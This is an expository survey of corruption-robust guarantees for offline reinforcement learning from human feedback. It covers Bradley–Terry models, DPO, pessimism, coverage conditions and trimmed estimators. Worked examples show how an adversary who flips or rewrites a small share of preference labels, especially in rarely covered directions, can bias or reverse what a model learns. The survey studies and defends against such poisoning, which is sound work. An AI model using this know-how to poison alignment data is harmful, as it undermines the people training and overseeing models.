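# Corruption-robust guarantees for offline reinforcement learning from human feedback

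## What is learned from the comparisons, and what can an adversary change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better, rather than on numerical scores. It is a standard way to make large language models behave as people want, and it is also used in robotics and games. In the offline version, the learner has a fixed dataset of comparisons and cannot collect more. A corruption-robust guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper bound on how much worse the trained system can be when someone has altered part of that dataset. The bound depends on the share altered and holds for every alteration within stated limits.

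*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees of this kind, and most later work starts from a version of its set-up.

### The comparisons

The dataset contains N records, each with two trajectories, τ⁰ and τ¹, and a label o. A trajectory lists the states a system passed through and the actions it took over H steps, where H is the horizon. The label is +1 if the annotator preferred τ¹ and −1 if the annotator preferred τ⁰. With language models, the horizon is usually a single step, where the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. In conference slides, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) show two explanations of quantum computing for a five-year-old, one about magic coins and one about superheroes. The learner sees only which explanation the annotator picked, not how much better it was.

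The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to amounts. It assumes that every trajectory has a hidden true reward r, and that

P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is logistic, so two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73.1% chance of being preferred, a difference of 2 gives 88.1%, and a difference of 4 gives 98.2%. The learner can therefore estimate the size of a reward difference from how often annotators prefer the worse trajectory. Tampering is hard to spot because uncorrupted data already contain many labels that favour the worse trajectory, including more than a quarter of the labels at a reward difference of 1.

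The formula depends only on differences in reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy in the penalized training problem described below. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The model also implies that preferences are transitive, but real preferences sometimes are not.

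### Policies, values and linear structure

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action at each step. Its value is the expected sum of rewards over the H steps when the policy chooses the actions. To prove anything about the value of a learned policy, one has to say how rewards and transitions in unseen states relate to those in the data. Mandal and colleagues do this with a linear Markov decision process, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define as follows. A known feature map φ turns each state and action into a vector of d numbers. At every step h there are an unknown vector θ_h and unknown measures μ_h such that

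- the reward is r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h;
- the probability of moving to state s′ is P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ_h(s′).

Feature vectors have length at most 1, and the vectors θ_h have length at most √d.

Any problem with finitely many states and actions satisfies the assumption if each state–action pair has its own feature, though d is then very large. With H = 1, the setting reduces to a linear bandit, a problem of one-off choices with linear rewards. Jin and colleagues also prove that, under every policy, the expected future reward from a state and action is linear in φ, so planning involves d numbers per step, however many states there are.

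Assuming linear rewards reduces reward estimation under the Bradley–Terry model to ordinary logistic regression. Let φ(τ) be the features of all H steps stacked into one vector, and let θ be the parameters stacked the same way. Then τ¹ wins with probability σ(xᵀθ), where x = φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰) is the feature difference. Each comparison gives information about θ only along its own x, so the estimate depends heavily on which directions the dataset covers. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, give another reason to keep the model linear. They knew of no corruption-robust maximum likelihood method beyond generalized linear models, which include logistic regression.

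How this applies to a language model is less obvious. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suggest using the network without its last layer as the feature map, so that θ holds the last layer's weights. This in effect treats the rest of the network as frozen, but preference training usually updates it too.

### Two routes from data to policy

The older route has two stages. The learner first fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the sum over all comparisons of

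−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Then it plans: it looks for a policy with high value under the fitted reward. In a linear Markov decision process this second stage is an offline planning problem, and the learner has to estimate the transitions from the recorded trajectories too. For language models the second stage is usually reinforcement learning on the objective

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

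where x is now a prompt and y a response. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before preference training, and β sets the price of moving. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward r, the penalized objective has an exact solution:

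π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The normalizing term Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one:

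−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Minimizing the average loss over the dataset is ordinary supervised learning. The quantity β log[π/π_ref], which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, serves as the reward.

Each training step on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair more wrongly. This weighting is sensible when the labels are clean. But if a label is reversed on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly, the policy appears to have misranked the pair badly, so the pair gets a large weight.

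*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates the effect of reversing a label for log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(θᵀφ). The reversal shifts that comparison's gradient by exactly βv, where v is the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. This shift does not depend on the current value of θ, so an attacker or defender with the dataset and the feature map can work out before training which reversals would move the gradient most.

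Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that under linear assumptions, reward modeling and DPO both start from a logistic regression of the labels on the same feature differences x. For the reward model, the regression parameter is the true reward parameter. For DPO, it is β times the difference between the parameters of the optimal policy and those of the reference policy. Corrupted labels bias both regressions in the same way, and the two methods differ only in how they use the estimate.

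### The suboptimality gap and pessimism

The theorems measure damage by the suboptimality gap, the value of a target policy minus the value of the learned policy:

V(π*) − V(π̂).

Both values use the true reward without the KL penalty, even when the learner trained with it. The target π* may be the optimal policy or any other policy chosen for comparison. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most H, so a bound larger than H is uninformative.

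More data does not drive the gap to zero when some of the data is corrupted. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why for the simpler task of estimating a mean. If two clean distributions are close enough, an adversary can turn both into the same corrupted distribution, and then no number of samples can distinguish them. Robust error bounds therefore tend to include a term that does not shrink with N, alongside one that does, typically like 1/√N. The term that remains depends on the corruption fraction ε, the largest share of the dataset that the adversary may alter. Mandal and colleagues mostly assume that N is large enough for the ε term to dominate, and state only that term.

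Planning with an estimated reward is risky even on clean data. A planner that searches for the policy with the highest estimated value tends to find policies whose value the estimate exaggerates, and the exaggeration is worst for behaviour that the dataset rarely shows. The remedy in this literature is pessimism. The learner does not trust a single fitted reward. It keeps every reward function whose likelihood comes within some slack of the best, and then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable member of that set Θ:

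π̂ = argmax over π of min over θ in Θ of [ V(π; θ) − V(π_ref; θ) ].

Here V(π; θ) is the value of π if θ is the reward parameter. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, with the right slack, the set includes the true reward with high probability. When it does, the learned policy's true advantage over the reference policy is at least as large as the worst-case figure. V(π_ref; θ) is subtracted because comparisons reveal only differences. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the confidence set can measure uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories but not about a single trajectory.

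*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the policy built on the plain maximum likelihood estimate can fail where a pessimistic version reaches a near-optimal rate. Corruption adds to the uncertainty, so the slack in the pessimistic estimate has to grow with ε. Ordinary DPO has no pessimistic step.

### Four adversaries

The literature uses four main corruption models, which differ in who decides which records to corrupt, what the adversary knows when deciding, and which parts of a record it may rewrite. The strength of a guarantee depends on the adversary it allows for, so a bound proved for one model can be meaningless for another.

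Random flipping, which involves no adversary, is the weakest form of corruption. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each label flips independently with the same probability ε, below one half, and that the learner knows ε, though in practice they tune it by cross-validation. If the better option wins with probability p in clean data, it wins with probability p + (1 − 2p)ε after the flips. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the best fit under the DPO loss gives this shifted probability. The flips move all probabilities towards one half by the same proportion, and none crosses it, so the better option still wins more often than not. A learner that knows ε can undo the shift, and the noise-corrected DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues removes the bias during training. Zhou, Wu and Orabona note that the model is equivalent to randomized response, a privacy technique that flips labels on purpose.

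*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines Huber label corruption by drawing each label independently from the mixture (1 − ε)Gᵢ + εBᵢ, where Gᵢ is the clean distribution for comparison i and Bᵢ is an arbitrary unknown one. An adversary may tailor Bᵢ to the prompt and the two responses, but it cannot choose which comparisons draw their labels from Bᵢ, and it does not see the realized clean labels. Random flipping is the special case in which Bᵢ always reverses the clean odds. In general the learner does not know Bᵢ, so it cannot recover the clean distribution by inverting a known formula.

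Strong corruption of labels removes both restrictions. Zhou, Wu and Orabona let the adversary inspect the whole dataset and then assign any label to at most εN records. It can target the comparisons that matter most and skip those that already have the label it wants. Yang and colleagues consider the same kind of attacker but let it reverse at most K labels, so that ε = K/N. The attacker can choose any K records, including ones that steer training towards a policy of its choice. They argue that such an attack is plausible in practice because it does not require inserting large numbers of new comparisons.

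Strong corruption of labels and features is the most powerful of the four. The adversary inspects the dataset and then rewrites up to εN records, trajectories included, so it can replace informative comparisons with invented ones. This is the strong contamination model that Diakonikolas and Kane define for general statistics, applied to preference data. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that, unlike Huber's adversary, this one sees the samples before choosing a strategy and can remove points as well as add them.

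The name a paper gives its contamination model does not always match its formal assumption. Mandal and colleagues use the term "Huber contamination" in both their paper and their slides, but their formal assumption describes the strong adversary, who inspects the clean dataset and arbitrarily modifies up to εN tuples, including both features and labels. Nika and colleagues adopt the same assumption and call it strong contamination. Zhou, Wu and Orabona also describe Mandal and colleagues' paper as treating strong corruption of both features and labels. A reader who relied on the name would think Mandal and colleagues' theorems were weaker than they are and would wrongly group them with the Huber results of *Square χPO*. Notation also varies, since both papers led by Zhou write α for the corruption fraction and reserve ε for privacy.

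### One feature, ten per cent

A small example shows how much the four adversaries differ. Suppose that every comparison has feature difference 1 and that the true parameter is also 1, so the better option wins 73.1% of the time. Let ε = 10%, and let N be large enough that sampling error is negligible. Because the feature differences are identical, the plain maximum likelihood estimate satisfies σ(θ) = q, where q is the observed win rate, so θ = log(q/(1 − q)).

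Out of 1,000 clean comparisons, the better option wins 731 and loses 269. Flipping 100 at random turns about 73 wins into losses and 27 losses into wins, which leaves 685 wins. A Huber adversary trying to make the estimate as low as possible chooses a bad distribution in which the better option always loses. It replaces 100 comparisons without seeing their labels, and 27 of those were already losses, so 658 wins remain. A strong adversary sees the labels and changes 100 wins to losses, which leaves 631.

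| Corruption at ε = 10% | Observed win rate | Estimate of θ (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| Random flipping | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| Huber label corruption, worst downward case | 0.658 | 0.65 |
| Strong corruption of labels, worst downward case | 0.631 | 0.54 |
| Strong corruption of labels and features, differences up to 2 | 0.631 | 0.25 |

In the last row the adversary turns the same 100 wins into losses and also changes their feature difference from 1 to 2, the largest value possible when feature vectors have length at most 1. Each altered record now shows a loss by an option with twice the advantage, and the estimate drops to a quarter of the truth. A difference above about 3.6 would turn the estimate negative, and the learner would prefer the worse option. This is one reason the theorems assume bounded features. In a dataset this simple the altered records would stand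 out, since every unaltered difference is 1. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that inspecting records this way stops working in high dimensions, where outliers can shift an average noticeably even though none of them looks suspicious by itself.

Raising the win rate causes a larger error than lowering it by the same amount. A strong label adversary who turns 100 losses into wins raises the win rate to 0.831 and the estimate to 1.59, an error of 0.59. Turning 100 wins into losses instead produces an error of 0.46. The errors differ because the inverse of the logistic function gets steeper towards 0 and 1, so the same change in win rate means a larger change in estimated reward. For the same reason, corruption causes larger errors when the true reward difference is large. If the true parameter were 3 instead of 1, the downward attack on labels would produce an error of about 1.25.

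Whether these estimation errors harm the policy depends on the decision. All five estimates in the table are positive, so a learner that only has to choose between the two options still picks the better one. But suppose an optional action adds one unit of the feature and also brings a known penalty of 0.7, so that its true net value is 0.3. Under the estimate from random flipping, its net value is 0.08, and the learner takes it. Under the Huber estimate, its net value is −0.05, so the learner declines it and the suboptimality gap is 0.3.

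The damage is easier to see with DPO. With β = 1 and a reference policy that is indifferent between the two responses, the trained policy reproduces the observed win rate. It chooses the better response 63.1% of the time after strong label corruption, compared with 73.1% on clean data. The responses differ in reward by 1, so expected reward falls by 0.1.

The corruption models also differ in what a better estimator could recover. If the learner knows that labels flipped at random with probability 10%, it can compute the true win rate, (0.685 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.731, and recover the true parameter from it. No such correction exists for the other adversaries. An observed win rate of 0.658 under Huber corruption is compatible with every true parameter from 0.49 to 1, because the adversary might have pushed the rate up or down. Under strong corruption of labels, a rate of 0.631 is compatible with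 every parameter from 0.12 to 1. More comparisons collected under the same conditions would not narrow either range. A pessimistic learner that compares the costly action with doing nothing plans with the lower end of the range, so it too rejects the action and forgoes the 0.3.

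## Why does it matter which behaviour the data cover?

In the one-feature example above, every comparison gave evidence about the same parameter, so an adversary who corrupted a tenth of the dataset controlled a tenth of the evidence. With many features, some directions in feature space appear in almost every comparison and others in only a handful, and a strong adversary can concentrate all its corruption on those few comparisons.

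### A direction that few comparisons show

As an example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and a feature differs between the two options in only a share p of them. In those comparisons, the options differ by 1 in that feature and in nothing else, and the true parameter is 1, so the better option wins 73.1% of the time. The adversary may change 100 labels, or 1% of the total.

If p is 4%, only 400 comparisons provide information about the feature, and the adversary can alter a quarter of them. It turns 100 of the 292 wins into losses. The win rate falls to 48% and the maximum likelihood estimate to −0.08, so the learner ranks the two options in the wrong order. In general, the adversary can alter a fraction ε/p of the comparisons that provide information about the feature.

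| Share p of comparisons showing the feature | Share of these the adversary can alter (ε = 1%) | Estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 4% | 25% | −0.08 |
| 2% | 50% | −1.20 |
| 1% or less | all | as low as the learner's limits allow |

When p is below ε, the adversary can rewrite every relevant comparison. But it only has to reverse the wins, and at ε = 1% it can reverse all of them for any p up to about 1.37%. An adversary who may also double the feature difference in the altered records pushes the estimate at p = 4% down to −0.34.

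An adversary can concentrate its corruption this way only if it can choose which records to corrupt. A Huber adversary with ε = 1% cannot, so it corrupts about 1% of the 400 comparisons, the same share as in the rest of the data, and lowers the estimate only to 0.96.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use the same idea in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* to prove that some loss is unavoidable when the learner observes rewards directly. With S states and A actions, at least one state–action pair makes up no more than 1/(SA) of the data. An adversary who attacks only that pair can shift its average observed reward by SA·ε. They call this a multi-task effect, because the learner must estimate many separate quantities from one mixed dataset and the adversary can attack the one with the least data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*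 (2023) has a lower bound of the same form, in which the unavoidable loss is the corruption per record divided by a coverage coefficient.

Poor coverage can make a learner fail even when no one has corrupted the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* proves this for plain maximum likelihood, using a dataset in which one direction appears in only one comparison. That comparison receives the less likely label about a quarter of the time, and the learner may then choose a poor action, which keeps its expected loss above 0.1.

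### Whose behaviour has to be covered?

The harm from a wrong estimate in some feature direction depends on whether a good policy needs that direction. Suppose an optional action adds one unit of the rare feature, with p = 4% and ε = 1% as before. If the true parameter is 1, the action is worth taking, but the learner sees a 48% win rate, declines it, and loses 1 unit of reward. Even a better learner could not be sure of avoiding this loss, because the observed rate is compatible with every parameter from −1.20 to 1.

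Now suppose the true parameter is −1 and the adversary turns 100 losses into wins, raising the estimate to 0.08. A learner that relies on the estimate takes the action and does worse by 1 than a target policy that does not take it. A pessimistic learner avoids this shortfall by not taking the action, because the parameter could be as low as −1.

Every algorithm needs data that cover what the target policy does. Some algorithms also need data that cover behaviour the target policy avoids, and the coverage conditions differ mainly in whether they require this.

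### Two matrices for one dataset

The learner estimates rewards from the comparisons and estimates transitions from the recorded trajectories. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses two coefficients when the transitions are unknown. One compares reward differences under the target policy with those in the data, and the other compares the states and actions the target policy visits with those in the recorded trajectories. The error bound is a sum of two terms, one for each coefficient.

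With linear features, Mandal and colleagues express the same division through two matrices:

- the difference covariance, Σ_diff = E[(φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹))(φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹))ᵀ];
- the average covariance, Σ_avg = E[(φ(τ⁰) + φ(τ¹))(φ(τ⁰) + φ(τ¹))ᵀ].

For a direction w, wᵀΣ_diff w is the mean squared difference between the two trajectories' feature vectors along w. In the rare-feature example, it equals p. The average covariance is built from the sum of the two feature vectors rather than their average.

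A dataset can have good coverage as measured by one matrix and none as measured by the other. For example, a robot might have a single steering feature, positive for left and negative for right, and every pair of clips might have the same two values.

| Steering in the two clips | Difference covariance | Average covariance | Second moment of single clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
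| 0.6 and −0.6 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the robot steers left equally in both clips. The learner can estimate where steering left leads, but it can't infer from the annotators' choices whether they like it. A target policy that steers less would have an unknown reward, even with unlimited clean data.

In the second row the choices do reveal the reward for steering, but the two features cancel in the sum, so the average covariance is zero. This need not prevent planning, because the single clips contain plenty of steering and a planner can use them one at a time. The second moment of single clips always equals (Σ_diff + Σ_avg)/4, so good average covariance is sufficient but not necessary for planning.

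In their joint analysis of reward modeling and DPO, Zhou and colleagues state their coverage condition only in terms of feature differences, because there are no transitions to learn with a one-step horizon.

### Uniform coverage

Uniform coverage is the strongest of the feature-based conditions. If L is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector, Mandal and colleagues require

Σ_diff ⪰ ξL·I, for some ξ > 0,

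which means that wᵀΣ_diff w is at least ξL for every direction w of length 1. For planning they require the same of Σ_avg. No direction can then be rare, and the reward is that the error bound grows almost in proportion to ε.

The constant ξ cannot be large in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues impose the condition on features of single state–action pairs, with length at most 1, and point out that ξ is then at most 1/d, because a fixed amount of variation is divided among d directions. They also note that their bound is vacuous when ε exceeds ξ. The adversary can then corrupt all the data along the weakest direction, just as it can when p is below ε.

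Read literally, the condition on Σ_diff cannot hold in a linear Markov decision process with several steps. The transition probabilities from any state and action add up to 1. So if m_h is the sum of the vectors μ_h(s′) over all next states, then φ(s, a)ᵀm_h = 1 for every state and action, and every feature difference at step h is zero along m_h. This does not matter, because moving θ_h along m_h adds the same constant to every reward at that step, which changes no preference and no ranking of policies. The average covariance is also zero along some combinations of these directions, which matter equally little. The sensible reading is that the data must cover all the other directions. Zhou and colleagues remove a similar redundancy by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero.

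### The relative condition number

It is usually enough to cover one good policy. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the policies that produced the two trajectories in each pair, and write Σ_diff(π, π′) for the difference covariance when π produces one trajectory and π′ the other. The relative condition number is

C = sup over w of [wᵀΣ_diff(π*, μ₁)w] / [wᵀΣ_diff(μ₀, μ₁)w],

where 0/0 counts as 0. The condition is that C is finite. A direction that the data never show does no harm if the target policy does not need it.

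In the rare-feature example, C = 1/p = 25 for a target policy that always differs from μ₁ by one unit of the feature. With ε = 1%, the adversary controls Cε = 25% of the relevant evidence.

Mandal and colleagues add a planning version of the ratio, with the target policy's own feature covariance in the numerator and Σ_avg in the denominator. They took the idea from Zhang and colleagues, who allow the target to be any policy with a finite ratio, not only the optimal one. When every state–action pair has its own feature, the ratio in Zhang and colleagues' setting is the largest factor by which a pair is more frequent under the target policy than in the data. Under this weaker condition, the guarantee in Mandal and colleagues' theorem improves more slowly as ε shrinks, at a rate of ε^(1/4).

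### The generalized coverage ratio

The value of a policy under linear rewards depends only on its average features, so a condition can concern that average alone. Mandal and colleagues require

E_π*[φ(τ)]ᵀ (Σ_avg)⁻² E_π*[φ(τ)] < ν.

Equivalently, there is a vector y with squared length below ν such that E_π*[φ(τ)] = Σ_avg y. The vector y gives weights for the recorded features that reproduce the target policy's average. If the target policy relies on something rare in the data, the few relevant records need large weights, so a corrupted record among them does more damage.

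The second form also makes sense when Σ_avg has no inverse. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a pseudo-inverse in that case and requires the target's average features to lie in the column space of the data's covariance matrix.

The ratio comes from *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues, 2023), which studied clean data with observed rewards and defined a family of ratios with Λ^(−2c) in the middle. Here Λ is the covariance of the recorded features and c is 1/2 or 1. Choosing c = 1/2 gives a tighter bound but requires the algorithm to know Λ. Mandal and colleagues use c = 1, which does not require this, and their error grows like √ε. *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (Neu and Okolo, 2024) later stressed that such a condition is weak, because the data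 have to cover only a single direction in feature space, not a whole subspace.

### Concentrability

Direct methods such as DPO often come with guarantees that do not assume linear features, so their coverage conditions compare probabilities instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure the coverage of a policy π by

E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

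where the reference policy π_ref produced the responses in the dataset. Single-policy concentrability means that this number is moderate for the target policy. All-policy concentrability means that it is moderate for every policy the learner might choose.

The gap between the two is enormous for language models. A policy that keeps only the best 4% of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions, has a coefficient of 25 however long the responses are. But a policy that always gives one particular 100-token response, where each token had a 50% chance under the reference model, has a coefficient of 2¹⁰⁰, more than 10³⁰. If the learner can represent such policies, a bound based on all-policy concentrability is useless.

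Huang and colleagues explain that algorithms without pessimism typically need the all-policy condition because they may choose any policy whose reward they overestimate. Zhou and colleagues note in *Square χPO* that DPO needs this condition, while pessimistic variants need data that cover only the target policy. With several agents, even a pessimistic method needs broader coverage, and Nika and colleagues also require the data to cover each player's deviations from an equilibrium.

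For tasks with many steps, it matters whether the ratio concerns single steps or whole trajectories. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* constructs problems with H steps in which the per-step ratio is C and the per-trajectory ratio is C^H. With a per-step ratio of 2 and ten steps, the trajectory ratio is 1,024. The paper also proves that, with per-step coverage alone, the expected loss in some problems stays above a constant however many comparisons the learner has. This holds even if the reward is a sum over steps, because the annotators judge only whole trajectories.

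### Which condition implies which

Several implications follow directly from the definitions:

- Uniform coverage of the difference covariance gives C ≤ 4L/ξ for every target policy, since no squared feature difference exceeds 4L². Uniform coverage of the average covariance gives a generalized coverage ratio of at most 1/ξ². Neither implication runs backwards.
- If the target policy is at most B times as likely as μ₀ to produce any trajectory, then C ≤ B. The reverse fails, because linear features let the learner generalize to trajectories that never occur in the data.
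- All-policy concentrability implies single-policy concentrability for any target policy the learner could choose.
- Uniform coverage does not imply concentrability. A few well-chosen responses can span every feature direction while the target policy gives responses that the dataset lacks.

With linear features, data that meet the reward condition also cover what planning needs. If C is finite for the difference covariance, the target policy's relative condition number against the second moment of single trajectories is at most 8C + 4. This follows from splitting the target's features into their difference from μ₁'s features plus μ₁'s features, and bounding the two parts separately. Mandal and colleagues' theorems need a separate planning assumption because they state the planning condition with Σ_avg, where features can cancel. The first row of the steering table shows that data can cover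 what planning needs without meeting the reward condition.

Mandal and colleagues and Gabbianelli and colleagues both point out that the relative condition number and the generalized coverage ratio are not directly comparable. With c = 1/2, the generalized ratio is at most d times the relative condition number, but no such ordering holds with c = 1. Suppose that there are 1,000 state–action pairs, each with its own feature, and the data come from the target policy itself. Coverage is then nearly ideal and the relative condition number is 1, but the generalized ratio with c = 1 is 1,000. This ratio also depends on the scale of the features, since halving every feature vector quadruples it but leaves the relative condition number unchanged.

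A simulation by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the effect of the squared inverse. They drew a million records with three features, set ε to 1%, and gradually reduced the variation in one direction. An uncertainty penalty based on Λ⁻² was initially close to the largest error an adversary could cause, but grew rapidly as coverage worsened. That error stayed bounded, as did a looser penalty based on Λ⁻¹.

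In other cases the generalized ratio is the smaller one. Suppose every recorded trajectory has features (0.6, 0), while the target policy produces (0.6, 0.6) half the time and (0.6, −0.6) otherwise. The second feature is always zero in the data, so the relative condition number is infinite. But the target's average features are (0.6, 0), the same as in the data, and the generalized ratio computed from single trajectories is only about 2.8. The learner can work out the average value of the target's two behaviours, though it cannot tell which is better.

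## How is near-linear dependence on corruption achieved under uniform coverage?

When the data vary in every feature direction, the adversary has no thinly covered direction to attack, and the learner can estimate the whole reward parameter. It can then fit one reward function and plan for it once, without a confidence set or a pessimistic planner. The resulting suboptimality gap shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Mandal and colleagues prove this for an adversary who rewrites both labels and trajectories. Their proof dates from February 2024, and they revised it in July 2026 after Zhou, Wu and Orabona pointed out an error. The algorithm below is the revised one.

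### The algorithm

1. Split the records at random, so that reward estimation and planning use different ones.
2. Estimate the covariance of the feature differences x with a method that tolerates corrupted records.
3. Rescale the feature differences with this estimate (whitening) and filter out records that stand out.
4. Fit the reward parameter θ by trimmed maximum likelihood.
5. Give the fitted reward and the remaining records to a planning algorithm that itself tolerates corruption.

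The 2024 version omits steps 2 and 3. It splits the dataset in half and then performs the trimmed fit. The adversary corrupts the data before the split, so in a large dataset the corrupted fraction of each half is close to ε.

The planner does not use the labels in its half of the data and computes the trajectories' rewards from the fitted θ. An adversary who can alter labels but not trajectories therefore harms only the reward estimate.

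Whitening makes planted features easier to find. Clean feature differences may vary widely in one direction and very little in another, so a value that is ordinary in the first would be suspicious in the second. Whitening multiplies every x by the inverse square root of the estimated covariance, which gives the clean data a variance close to 1 in all directions. A much larger variance in some direction then suggests planted records. A typical filter finds the direction of largest variance, removes records that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has unusually large variance.

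The filtered set is stable, in the sense used in robust statistics. This means that for any subset with at least a (1−ε) share of the records, the mean in any direction is within some tolerance ρ of the true mean, and the variance is within ρ²/ε of 1. For whitened features, Mandal and colleagues prove that ρ is of order ε√log(1/ε), multiplied by a factor that grows as coverage gets worse. Stability matters because the trimmed fit will discard a further ε share of the records, and the bounds must hold whichever ones it discards.

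### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Ordinary maximum likelihood has to account for every record, including the planted ones. The trimmed version may ignore an ε share of them. With n records available for the reward, it solves

θ̂ = argmax over θ of max over S with |S| = (1−ε)n of Σ_{i∈S} log P_θ(oᵢ | xᵢ).

Searching all subsets S is hopeless for any realistic n. Mandal and colleagues instead use an alternating method that Pranjal Awasthi, Abhimanyu Das, Weihao Kong and Rajat Sen proposed in 2022 for generalized linear models. It repeats two easy steps:

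- keep the (1−ε)n records to which the current θ gives the highest likelihood;
- refit θ to these records by logistic regression, with the length of θ limited to √(Hd).

Neither step can lower the likelihood of the kept records, and the method stops once a round improves it by less than a threshold, which the proof sets at ε². The resulting subset and parameter are approximately stationary, meaning that the likelihood of the kept records no longer rises steeply in the direction of the true parameter. This is enough for the proof, even though the pair may not be the best possible.

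The one-feature example from the first section has 1,000 comparisons with feature difference 1, a true parameter of 1, and ε = 10%. The trimmed fit discards the 100 records with the least likely labels. As long as the estimate is positive, the better option lost in all of these records.

| Data | Plain estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 100 wins turned into losses | 0.54 | 0.85 |
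| The same, with the feature difference doubled in those records | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 100 losses turned into wins | 1.59 | 2.49 |

Trimming works best in the third row. A loss by an option with twice the usual advantage is the least likely kind of record, so the fit discards exactly the 100 that the adversary altered. Trimming makes the estimate worse in the last row, because the adversary has already removed 100 losses and the fit removes 100 more. The estimate is too high even on clean data, because preference data naturally contain surprising labels and the fit discards some of them as corrupted.

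The errors in the table all shrink roughly in proportion to ε, as the theorem requires. But there is no theoretical reason to prefer trimming when only labels are corrupted. Zhou and colleagues report that Awasthi and colleagues' analysis of trimming gives an error of order ε·log(1/ε) for label corruption, while their own analysis of plain maximum likelihood gives order ε.

### Planning with corrupted trajectories

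For the last step Mandal and colleagues use robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Least-squares value iteration works backwards from the final step. When it reaches step h, it already has an estimate V̂_{h+1}(s′) of how much reward can still follow from each next state s′. For every recorded transition it forms the target

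r_h(s, a) + V̂_{h+1}(s′)

and regresses these targets on the features φ(s, a). In a linear Markov decision process the expected target is exactly linear in φ, so the regression has the right form. Its coefficients w_h give every action an estimated value φ(s, a)ᵀw_h, and the policy chooses the action with the highest one. R-LSVI replaces each ordinary regression with one that tolerates corrupted records.

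Under uniform coverage the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

Õ( H^(5/2)·poly(d)/(ξ√N) + H³ε/ξ ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. Mandal and colleagues quote this bound without deriving it, but a rough count reproduces both terms. Suppose that each of the H regressions gets its own N/H records, so that its targets do not depend on the records it uses.

- **One regression.** The targets can be as large as H, and feature vectors have length at most 1. If a share ε′ of the records is corrupt, they can shift the average product of feature and target by an amount of order Hε′. The regression divides this by the variation in the features, which is at least ξ in every direction. The error in w_h is therefore of order Hε′/ξ. Sampling adds an error of order (H/ξ)·√(H/N), times some power of d.
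- **All H steps.** A policy that trusts these estimates loses at most about twice the sum of the errors at the individual steps. This multiplies both errors by H. The sampling part becomes H^(5/2)/(ξ√N), as in the quoted bound, and the corruption part becomes H²ε′/ξ.
- **Uneven corruption.** In the worst case all εN corrupted records land in the same part of N/H records and make up a share Hε of it. If every regression has to tolerate that much, then ε′ = Hε and the corruption part is H³ε/ξ.

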